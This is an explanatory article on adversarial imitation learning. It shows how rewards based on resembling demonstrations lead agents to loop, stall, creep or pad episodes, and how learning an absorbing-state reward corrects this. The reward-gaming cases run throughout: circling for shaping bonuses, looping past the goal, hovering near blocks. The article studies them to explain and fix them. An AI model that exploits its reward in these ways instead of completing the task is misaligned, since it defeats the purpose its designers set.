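# Loops, stalling and padding under rewards for resembling demonstrations

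## How a classifier becomes a reward, and why the length of an episode matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to define the reward first, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Imitation learning instead uses recordings of a demonstrator, which is a person, program or model that already behaves as the agent should. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert".

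One family of methods trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, then rewards the agent at each step according to the probability the classifier assigns to that step having come from the demonstrator. A resemblance reward is any reward that depends in this way on how much behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. Researchers have used such rewards to train simulated bodies to run from a few recordings, and related rewards are now used to train language models. These rewards also have a characteristic failure. If every step that looks right earns something, more steps earn more, so the agent may do best by circling, hovering, repeating itself or putting off the end of the task. Much of this follows from simple arithmetic, which a small example can show.

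### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five cells, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it occupies. Its possible actions at each step are to move left, move right or switch off. An episode begins with the robot in cell 1 and ends when it reaches the dock or switches off. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. The rule may involve chance, such as going right nine times out of ten in cell 2.

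Suppose reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, discounted so that later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, often 0.99. A robot that goes straight to the dock gets its reward on the fourth step, after three steps of discounting, so its return is 0.99³, or about 0.970. If it takes one step back and one step forward on the way, its return is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Delay lowers the return slightly, so the direct policy is best.

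The episode ends at the dock, but it is mathematically convenient to let time run on for ever, so theorists add a notional "absorbing state" that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed that imitation methods commonly give this state a reward of zero, often without saying so. This convention makes no difference in the corridor as it stands, but it matters a great deal once a classifier supplies the rewards.

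### Training a policy against a classifier

Suppose the robot no longer gets a reward for reaching the dock and has only a few recordings of a person steering it there. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to copy the recorded action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the robot into a state the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one.

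Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed the method that most later work builds on, usually under the acronym GAIL. It needs a policy and a discriminator, a neural network that takes in a state and an action and puts out a number D between 0 and 1. Let D stand for the probability that the pair comes from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon define it the other way round, as the probability that the pair comes from the policy, which only swaps D and 1 − D.) Training then repeats a short cycle:

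1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of rollouts, a rollout being one episode under that policy.
2. The discriminator takes a training step on the rollouts and the recordings, so that D goes up on the recordings and down on the rollouts.
3. The new discriminator assigns a reward to every step of the rollouts, and the policy takes one reinforcement learning step towards a higher return. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in a single update.

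In symbols, the two networks pull in opposite directions on

E_demonstrator[log D(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

The discriminator raises this quantity and the policy lowers it. The last term is a bonus for randomness in the policy. Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

Why should this produce imitation? The answer runs through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with early visits weighing more than late ones:

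ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ γ^t P(s_t = s).

In the person's recordings, the pair "cell 1, right" has weight 1. The next three pairs have weights 0.99, 0.980 and 0.970, and every pair with "left" in it has weight 0. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so a policy that visits every pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does is the demonstrator's policy. Exact matching is useless in practice because a few recordings leave out most of what the demonstrator would do, so GAIL penalises the difference between the two occupancy measures instead of requiring an exact match. Ho and Ermon proved that the best score the discriminator can reach equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a gauge of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The policy moves its visits towards the demonstrator's by lowering that score.

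Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run, using recordings of only about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder simulations it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer recordings. Ten years later, *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field's standard procedure as alternating between a reward update that widens the gap between demonstrator and learner and a policy update that narrows it.

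### Three formulas and their signs

The third step of the cycle hides a choice. Given D, what number should the policy receive? Three formulas are in common use. With natural logarithms they give these values:

| Reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| log D | always negative | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

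The first is the reward GAIL uses, under the convention that D is the probability that a sample came from the demonstrator. The third is the discriminator's raw output before the network converts it into a probability, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity and is symmetric around zero.

All three formulas increase with D, so they rank any two single steps in the same order. They differ in which values of D give positive or negative rewards, which matters because the reward in the absorbing state is zero. Under −log(1 − D), even a step at D = 0.1, where the discriminator's odds are nine to one against the demonstrator, earns 0.105, which is more than the agent gets after the episode ends. Under log D, even a very convincing step at D = 0.9 earns −0.105, so ending the episode prevents further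 losses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. Positive rewards encourage survival bias, a pull towards longer episodes that comes from the form of the reward, not the demonstrations. Negative rewards encourage termination bias, a pull towards ending the episode as quickly as possible.

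The strength of these pulls is easiest to see when the discriminator cannot tell the policy from the demonstrator and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere. Successful training should end this way, because even odds are the best guess when both visit every pair equally often. Every step then earns the same constant reward c, which is 0.693, −0.693 or 0 depending on the formula.

If episodes never end, a constant does no harm. Every policy collects c + γc + γ²c + …, which sums to c/(1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change which policy is best. If the episode ends after T steps, however, the sum breaks off early and comes to

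c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

which depends on T. And T is something the policy can influence.

In the corridor example, suppose the reward is −log(1 − D) and the discriminator is stuck at 0.5. A robot that switches off on its first step gets a return of 0.69. One that goes straight to the dock, exactly like the person in the recordings, gets 2.73, and one that paces up and down for ever gets 69.3. Under log D, these returns become negative and the ranking reverses, so switching off at once is best and pacing is worst. Only the third formula gives all three behaviours the same return, which is zero.

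Under GAIL's original reward, then, a policy that has matched the demonstrator perfectly can still raise its return by ceasing to match. Ho and Ermon's theory does not have this problem, because it assumes that interaction never ends. The time after the dock then counts as an endless visit to the absorbing state. The four steps along the corridor make up only 3.94 of a total weight of 100, and the remaining 96 or so falls after the dock. A program that stops recording at the dock and gives zero reward from then on therefore leaves most of the occupancy measure out of the comparison.

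A real discriminator would learn to give pacing lower scores, which would reduce the policy's reward. Whether the reward falls far enough to discourage pacing depends on the numbers, and Kostrikov and colleagues built a three-state task in which it doesn't fall far enough.

The sign does no damage if every episode has the same fixed length, because T is then the same for all policies and the constant drops out again. The sign can also help. Kostrikov and colleagues noted that −log(1 − D) has worked well on tasks where staying in the episode is a large part of the job, such as controlling a simulated body whose episode ends when it falls over. They concluded that a learner can often succeed on such tasks with any reward that stays positive, so a high score is weak evidence that the discriminator has captured what the demonstrator was doing. Several of Ho and Ermon's tasks are of this kind,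 including the humanoid, their most striking success.

The third formula is neutral only at D = 0.5. A policy that the discriminator can usually tell apart from the demonstrations will get mostly negative rewards, which push it to end the episode quickly, as log D does. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* therefore goes too far in concluding that rewards which can take either sign are unbiased.

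### Circling for a bonus

Researchers had seen agents go round in circles for reward long before anyone trained discriminators. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They gave it extra reward for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. It earned the bonus on half of each circle and lost nothing on the other half. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells a similar story, which it traces to Ng, Harada and Russell, about a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it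 and vibrate.

Such additions to the task's own reward are called reward shaping, and they are meant to speed up learning. Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the bicycle's problem with a small example. A row of four positions leads to a goal worth 100, each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, an ordinary forward move earns a net +2, while a backward move still earns −1. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 106. Each detour of one move back and one forward adds 1 to the total, so the agent can keep increasing its reward by repeating the detour forever and never reaching the goal.

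Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses are safe from this. Their answer starts by attaching a score Φ, the potential, to every state, for example a score that rises as the goal gets nearer. The bonus for a move from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still add 3 to the reward for a move forward, but they now also subtract 3 for a move back. A move back and a move forward therefore total −2, the same as without the bonus.

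The general proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Write the bonuses of three successive moves with their discounts:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Over T moves, this telescoping sum reduces to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If terminal states have potential zero, every episode that reaches one collects a total bonus of −Φ(s₀), whatever path it took, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies.

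A loop of L moves that returns to s₀ collects a bonus of (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is small but not zero, and positive if Φ(s₀) is negative. But the loop also delays the rest of the episode, whose bonus shrinks from −Φ(s₀) to −γ^LΦ(s₀), and the two changes cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against stating this result carelessly, because single moves within a loop may earn a positive bonus even though no policy can raise its total by looping.

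Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus on transitions not of this form, apart from a positive linear rescaling of the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids with walls or lava in the way. One bonus, like the bicycle's, rewarded each increase in potential but did not penalise decreases. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells for ever would yield about 2.0 in discounted bonus, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with that bonus learned the task. A true potential that followed the shortest path round the obstacles sped up learning on the lava grid. On the other grid, when the agent could see only a 5 × 5 patch around itself, some runs with this potential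 also got stuck in loops. Shifting the potential by a constant, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a small gain, did not free them. The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent can fail to find that policy for other reasons.

The same algebra shows when a constant reward c per step, like the one in the corridor, is harmless. Suppose every state before the end has potential −c/(1 − γ). Then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals c on every step except the last. The terminal state must have potential zero, so the last step must give a reward of c/(1 − γ). For a resemblance reward stuck at 0.693, with γ = 0.99, that final reward is 69.3, but the usual convention gives 0.693 and then nothing. Survival bias comes from leaving out this larger final reward, and the learned reward for the absorbing state that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is one way to supply it.

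Ng and colleagues' theorem, however, does not directly cover rewards for resembling demonstrations. It concerns shaping, which adds a bonus to a task reward without changing the best policy for that task. Imitation learning usually has no task reward to add to, so Bahrpeyma puts learned rewards that replace the original in a separate category. GAIL's rewards also have the wrong form for the theorem, because they depend on the state and action themselves, not on a change in score. An agent that returns to the same state and repeats the action therefore earns the reward again, and nothing on the way back cancels it.

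One resemblance reward does have the right form, under strict conditions. Xu and colleagues proved that if a demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their long-run value, the logarithm of the probability its policy gives to an action is a shaped version of the true reward. This log-probability equals the true reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the present one, so the demonstrator's own value function serves as Φ. Differences in return between policies are the same under either reward. But their episodes all last exactly H steps, so no policy can earn more by staying longer.

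## A three-state task in which looping beats the demonstrator

When episodes can end early, the agent has some control over how many rewards it collects. Kostrikov and colleagues built what is probably close to the smallest task in which an agent can use this control to collect more reward than the demonstrator. It has a starting state 1, a middle state 2, and a goal that ends the episode. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can move to the goal or back to state 1. The demonstrator takes the shortest route, 1 → 2 → goal. A second agent turns back once and goes 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal.

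The looping agent takes every step the demonstrator takes, plus one the demonstrator never takes. The discriminator gives that extra step a low score, but with the reward −log(1 − D), this doesn't make the detour worse than skipping it.

### Comparing the two returns

Write r₁₂ for the reward on the step from 1 to 2, r₂₁ for the step back, and r₂g for the step to the goal. The two returns are

demonstrator: r₁₂ + γr₂g

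looping agent: r₁₂ + γr₂₁ + γ²r₁₂ + γ³r₂g.

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by γ, the looping agent earns more whenever

r₂₁ + γr₁₂ > (1 − γ²)r₂g.

The right-hand side is the price of delay, since the final reward now arrives two steps later. The left-hand side is what the agent picks up in the meantime. A fully trained discriminator gives the step back a D of 0, because that step never occurs in the demonstrations, and −log(1 − 0) is zero. So r₂₁ drops out, and the condition becomes

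r₁₂ > ((1 − γ²)/γ) · r₂g.

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of r₂g is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02. The first step therefore only has to be worth 2% of the last one for the loop to pay. Kostrikov and colleagues put D at 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the last, which makes the first step worth 63% of the last. In natural logarithms, the sums are:

| Step | D | Reward | Demonstrator collects | Looping agent collects |
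|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 + 0.679 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 2/3 | 1.099 | 1.088 | 1.066 |
| Return | | | 1.78 | 2.44 |

The delay lowers the looping agent's return by 0.022, and the second pass from state 1 to state 2 adds 0.679. The paper's rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant, so the returns become 0.77 and 1.06, and looping still earns the higher return.

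### Where one half and two thirds come from

Kostrikov and colleagues state the two values of D without deriving them, but counting steps is enough to recover them. For any step, the best possible discriminator outputs the share of the demonstrator's steps that are of that kind, divided by the sum of that share and the policy's. Half of the demonstrator's steps go from 1 to 2 and half go from 2 to the goal. Of the looping agent's four steps, two go from 1 to 2, one goes back, and one reaches the goal. Hence

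D(1 → 2) = ½ / (½ + ½) = 1/2

D(2 → goal) = ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3

D(2 → 1) = 0 / (0 + ¼) = 0.

These outputs come from a discriminator that has already trained on the looping agent's behaviour. It gives the step back the lowest possible score, but that score produces a reward of zero, and it would take a reward of about −0.66 to make the loop no longer worthwhile. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tuned robot policies with a reward that is negative for wrong actions in states the demonstrations cover. The step back from state 2 is such an action, but −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it cannot penalise that step.

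The result does not depend on how the discriminator's training batch is put together. The shares above assume equal numbers of steps from the agent and the demonstrator. With equal numbers of whole episodes, the looping agent contributes twice as many 1 → 2 steps as the demonstrator, so D falls to 1/3 on that step and to 1/2 on the last. The returns are then 1.09 for the demonstrator's route and 1.48 for the loop.

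The same counting extends the published example to any average number of loops. Suppose a policy turns back n times per episode on average. It then takes n + 1 steps from 1 to 2, n steps back and one step to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 always makes up half the total, so its D stays at 1/2. Only the last step's D changes with n. It equals (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the reward for that step is ln(n + 2).

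Setting n = 0 gives perfect imitation, with D = 1/2 on both demonstrated steps. Neither the demonstrator nor the imitator ever steps back, so D is undefined for that step. If the reward for stepping back is again zero, which is the assumption least favourable to looping, the demonstrator's route returns 1.38 and a single loop returns 2.05. As in the corridor, training does not settle at perfect imitation.

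In principle, the discriminator eventually steers the policy back to the goal. As the policy loops more, it reaches the goal less often in its rollouts, so reaching the goal becomes a stronger sign of the demonstrator and earns a higher reward. But that reward grows only logarithmically. At γ = 0.99, the final step would have to be worth about 34.5 before going straight to the goal became the better choice, and ln(n + 2) reaches 34.5 when n is around 10¹⁵. Many programs could not give a reward that large anyway. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* notes that implementations cap the reward at log(1/ε), for some small number ε, to keep training stable. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the cap is 18.4.

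A lower discount factor would help, because it penalizes delay more heavily. Under perfect imitation, looping no longer beats the demonstrator once γ falls below 0.618. But an agent with so low a γ is hardly usable, since it values a reward ten steps away at less than 1% of its size. Kostrikov and colleagues note more generally that GAIL with this reward can converge to the demonstrator's policy only for certain values of γ, which depend heavily on the task.

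### Why the matching guarantee does not prevent it

This seems to contradict Ho and Ermon, who proved that the policy's objective is to minimize its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator. Computed from the shares of steps above, that divergence is zero for the demonstrator's route and about 0.22 for the loop, so the loop is worse by this measure.

The discriminator also gives the demonstrator's route a higher average reward per step, 0.90 against 0.62 for the loop, using the rewards in the table. But reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, not the average, and the loop's four steps at 0.62 add up to more than the demonstrator's two at 0.90.

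In Ho and Ermon's setting, episodes never end, so every policy's discounted visits add up to the same total, 100 at γ = 0.99, and maximizing the summed reward is the same as maximizing the average. The looping agent's two extra steps take 1.95 of that total from the time after the goal. If that time earned 0.693 per step, the agent would lose more by looping than it gained, because one of the extra steps earns nothing. But the reward after the goal is usually set to zero, so the agent loses nothing by arriving late, and the guarantee no longer applies.

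According to the blog post *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods & Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a reviewer of Kostrikov and colleagues' paper objected that the problems came from incorrect implementations of the task, not from shortcomings of the algorithms. The abstract of the published version also attributes the bias to standard implementations, which handle absorbing states inadequately. The objection is mathematically correct, but published scores come from running these implementations, so the bias can still affect them.

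### Running the example on real code

A derivation for a converged discriminator doesn't show what happens in actual training, where the discriminator never quite converges. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, turns the three-state example into two tests. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. The true reward is +1 per step in the first test, which makes staying optimal, and −1 per step in the second, which makes leaving at once optimal. The imitation algorithms receive demonstrations from an optimal policy but not the rewards. In the second test, that policy leaves at once, like the demonstrator in Kostrikov and colleagues' example.

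Freire and colleagues trained three implementations of GAIL, with 15 runs each. Two of them, from the software libraries Stable Baselines and imitation, matched the demonstrator where staying was best but did worse than a random policy where leaving was best, because a random policy occasionally reaches the exit by chance. Lack of data cannot explain the result, because the task has only three states and each learner had 500,000 steps of demonstration and 500,000 steps of training.

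The third implementation had the opposite bias. It matched the demonstrator where leaving was best and did worse than random where staying was best. All three programs are called GAIL, so a comparison between "GAIL" and a rival on tasks with variable episode length may partly reflect the reward signs that the two programmers happened to choose.

### Stalling without a loop

An agent with continuous actions can stall without turning back. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it can collect positive reward by taking small actions that keep it close to the states in the demonstrator's recordings, without trying to finish the task. For example, a robot arm that should reach for a block can creep towards it or tremble in place.

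The discriminator takes actions as well as states as input, so it can learn that the demonstrator did not creep, but even a low score gives a positive reward. Suppose the demonstrator finishes in ten steps and a policy that copies it perfectly receives 0.693 on each, for a return of 6.63. Another policy creeps, and the discriminator assigns it a D of 0.1 at every step, for a reward of 0.105 per step. After 99 steps, the creeping policy's return is higher than the perfect copy's, and if it never finishes, its return approaches 10.5.

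Even an ideal discriminator leaves an incentive to loop. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* considers an "oracle" that gives a fixed reward for the demonstrator's action in each state and nothing for any other action. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* makes the same assumption, and both conclude that the agent is still drawn to loops and small movements. Creeping earns nothing if every small action counts as wrong. But the agent can still earn reward by looping, because it can follow the demonstrator for a while and then alternate between a demonstrated action and one that undoes it, receiving the fixed reward on every second step.

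Half the reward forever can be worth more than the full reward for a short time. At γ = 0.99, the endless alternation beats finishing whenever the demonstrator has 69 or fewer steps left. On a long task, the best policy under this oracle would therefore copy the demonstrator for most of the way and then stall before the end. An evaluation that scored only how closely each early step resembled the recordings would miss this failure.

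### Hopper with an untrained discriminator

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent can learn from a reward's positive sign alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward and whose episode ends when it falls. They replaced the trained discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.693 per step. Without demonstrations or a learned reward, the agent still reached returns of around 1,000 on the task's true reward, about a third of the demonstrator's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

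In the version of Hopper distributed with the Gymnasium software library, the robot gets 1 point for each step in which it stays "healthy", plus a reward for forward speed, and the episode stops after 1,000 steps. A robot that stays up for the whole episode and goes nowhere would score roughly 1,000. A score of 1,000 may therefore mean that the agent learned to stand and little else, although a shorter run with some real hopping could give the same total.

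Beating behavioural cloning is less impressive than it sounds, because Kostrikov and colleagues, following Ho and Ermon, made the imitation tasks harder by keeping only every twentieth step of the recordings. They say that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full recordings. It is more useful to look at the scale on which such results are usually reported, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator. Training on a constant reward can score 0.3 on Hopper, so an imitation method that scores 0.3 there has not necessarily learned anything from the demonstrations. On such a task, the score to beat is the constant reward's rather than the random policy's.

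The maintainers of imitation, one of the libraries that Freire and colleagues tested, go further in its documentation and recommend testing imitation algorithms only on episodes of fixed length. The designer's choice to end Hopper's episode when the robot falls already contains information about what the robot should do. On some common benchmarks, they write, a learner can solve the task by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Their implementation of GAIL now stops with an error by default if the episode length varies.

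There is some independent evidence, and it is mixed. vluzko (2019), in *Submission for issue #63*, tried to replicate the paper for a reproducibility challenge. One reviewer wrote that the attempt showed the paper's claim about reward functions to be invalid and the matching figure not to be reproducible. Another complained that the attempt had used only one random seed, and that unresolved differences in the handling of terminal states might explain some of the discrepancies. This evidence is too weak to overturn the original result, but the Hopper figure is less secure than its frequent citation might suggest.

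Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, also failed to get agents to learn from constant rewards, in experiments where the agents saw only images. Dsouza suggests that the difficulty of learning from images, too little tuning or the choice of discount factor might be responsible. In a different test, Dsouza trained a discriminator only on the agent's own behaviour, without demonstrations, and used the reward log D, which is always negative. Agents quickly learned several mazes and grid worlds where the episode ends at the goal, while a version of GAIL that used demonstrations failed. The method without demonstrations failed on a grid with lava, where an episode can end well or badly. One would expect this if agents had learned the earlier tasks because the reward was negative, since an incentive to end the episode doesn't favour a good ending over a bad one.

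### The Kuka arm and 600 demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the opposite case, tasks where a positive reward encourages the wrong behavior. They simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block up against another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded the demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand controller.

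With the reward −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of the end of the episode, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations and every step of each recording kept. The paper's algorithm, which also learns a reward for the absorbing state, quickly learned to imitate the same recordings. The demonstrations, though noisy, therefore contained enough information, but the uncorrected method could not use it. On Hopper, an agent got a third of the way with no demonstrations. On tasks like these, the number of demonstrations and the quality of the discriminator evidently matter less than whether the sign of the reward suits the task.

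The Kuka result does not cleanly confirm the three-state example. Kostrikov and colleagues measured whether the arm completed its task, but they do not describe what it did when it failed. The natural guess is that it hovered near the blocks, since the agent could make its movements arbitrarily small. The comparison also seems to change two things at once. The pseudocode for their algorithm uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be negative, whereas the failed runs used −log(1 − D). If the successful runs followed the pseudocode, some of the improvement may come from the new formula rather than the new treatment of episode endings.

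## Learning what the end of an episode is worth

In the three-state task, looping earns more reward than finishing because the agent gets nothing for the time after it reaches the goal. Rewarding that time could fix the problem, but the right amount depends on the task. A reward large enough to make a robot arm finish could also lead a hopping robot to fall over. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set the amount, using the same recordings from which it learns to score every other step.

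### Putting the absorbing state into the data

The correction turns the absorbing state from a notional device into a real entry in the training data:

1. Each state gets one extra number, an indicator, which is 0 for every ordinary state. The absorbing state has a 1 there and zeros everywhere else.
2. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the program redirects its last transition to the absorbing state and adds one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself. It does this to the demonstrator's recordings and to the policy's rollouts alike.
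3. The discriminator trains on these transitions along with all the others, so it learns a D for the absorbing state. The reward formula turns that D into a reward, r(s_a).
4. The agent's return now includes r(s_a) for every step after the end.

The last step of an episode used to contribute r(s_T,a_T) and nothing more. It now contributes

r(s_T,a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + … = r(s_T,a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ).

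At γ = 0.99, the learned reward is multiplied by 99. With the reward −log(1 − D) and D = 1/2 throughout, the last step is worth 0.693 + 68.6, or 69.3. This equals the final reward needed, by the shaping algebra, to make a constant reward per step harmless.

The pseudocode adds these transitions only to episodes that reached a terminal state, not to those that ran into a time limit. This lets the same procedure suit both tasks where the agent should avoid ending the episode and tasks where it should end it. A good demonstrator on Hopper is still upright when time runs out, so the recordings contain no absorbing states. A policy that falls does produce absorbing states in its rollouts, and the discriminator learns to attribute them to the policy, with D near 0. When the task is to reach something, the recordings end in the absorbing state and an untrained policy seldom gets there, so D is high.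 *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern, in which the learned reward tends to be low where the agent has to stay "alive" and high where it has to finish quickly.

The method has some practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* points out that it turns a finite task into an infinite one and needs extra code wrapped around the environment. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* warns that the method may be hard to implement or train when the agent sees only images. A programmer can't simply append an indicator to an image as they could to a list of numbers. The method also uses a single absorbing state for every kind of ending, which causes trouble when an episode can end in several ways.

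### Why the value is learned step by step

The formula for the final return suggests a shortcut. A program could take the current r(s_a), multiply it by 99 and add the result to the last reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm instead relies on its critic, a network that estimates the return from each state and action. The critic learns from one transition at a time, moving its estimate towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. The absorbing state is its own next state, so a full update there is

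Q ← r(s_a) + γQ.

Starting from zero, k such updates give r(s_a)(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which slowly approaches the closed form as k grows. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 full updates to get halfway.

Kostrikov and colleagues say only that the closed-form shortcut was "much less stable" in practice, probably because the discriminator keeps changing during training. Suppose D for the absorbing state rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises its reward from 0.693 to 0.916. The shortcut immediately adds 22 to the value of finishing, about what 32 ordinary steps earn. The first step-by-step update adds only 0.22 to the critic's estimate for the absorbing state, so little harm is done if D soon falls back.

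A later method, *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. It uses the closed form but has no discriminator whose output drifts. It trains the critic directly, pulling the rewards the critic implies towards one fixed number on the demonstrator's steps and another on the policy's, for example 1 and −1. With those numbers and γ = 0.99, the absorbing state is worth 100 or −100 throughout training. *LS-IQ* also proves that, for a given reward, the closed form gives the same values as step-by-step updating.

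They also tried the closed form on a small task in which a point mass must reach an area in the middle of a field, and entering a red zone ends the episode. The agent solved the task with the closed form, but did not reach the goal consistently with the rule from IQ-Learn, an earlier method that gives the absorbing state a value of zero. The two algorithms differ from Kostrikov and colleagues' in too many ways to show why the closed form was unstable there, but it can evidently work when the reward it is computed from stays fixed.

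### The three-state task with the correction

Return to the route 1 → 2 → goal and the detour that turns back once. With a reward r_a for each step after the goal, the loop pays only if

r₂₁ + γr₁₂ > (1 − γ²)r₂g + γ(1 + γ)r_a.

The last term is new. The looping agent reaches the absorbing state two steps late, so it misses two rewards there, which total 1.97 times r_a at γ = 0.99. Previously it lost only about 2% of the reward for the final step.

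Suppose the policy matches the demonstrator and D is 1/2 on every step that the demonstrator takes, including the absorbing state. The demonstrator's route then earns 0.693 per step for ever, or 69.3. The loop earns the same except on the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. If that step earns zero, the loop's return is lower by 0.99 × 0.693, which leaves 68.6. (If D were 1/2 on the step back too, both routes would earn 69.3 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.)

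The discriminator's outputs change once it has trained on the looping agent. The demonstrator's episode now has three transitions and the looping agent's has five, because each gains one from the absorbing state to itself. Counting shares as before gives a D of 5/11 for the step from 1 to 2, 5/8 for the step to the goal and 5/8 for the absorbing state. The four cases compare as follows:

| Policy on which the discriminator trained | Reward after the goal | Demonstrator's route | One loop |
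|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | zero | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| Perfect imitator | learned | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Looping agent | zero | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Looping agent | learned | 97.7 | 96.4 |

The learned reward reverses the ranking in both cases without any change to the formula −log(1 − D). It need not be very accurate, because D for the absorbing state would have to fall from its value under perfect imitation to below about 0.29 before looping again gave a higher return than finishing. The correction also removes the creeping agent's incentive never to finish, since that could earn it at most 10.5, while finishing now leads to a return of about 69.

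However, the demonstrator's route beats the loop by only 0.69 out of 69.3, or 1%, because most of each return comes from the same endless stretch after the goal. A critic whose estimates are off by a few per cent, in different directions for the two routes, could still give the loop a higher value.

### The Kuka arm and half a million trained agents

On the Kuka arm, the corrected algorithm learned quickly from the same 600 demonstrations that the uncorrected one had completely failed to learn from. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in learning curves but give no success rates in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other results.

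In the three-state task, the learned reward is enough by itself. This makes it plausible that the learned reward, and not the possible change of reward formula, was mainly responsible for the result on the Kuka arm, but a small calculation can't establish that.

In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied the reward formula and the use of the absorbing state separately. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, choosing over 50 details of the algorithm at random, including these two. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen it is holding, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. Where episode length varied, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but this advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was used. They concluded that the bias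 had been driving much of the learning, and they call the absorbing state "crucial" wherever episodes vary in length.

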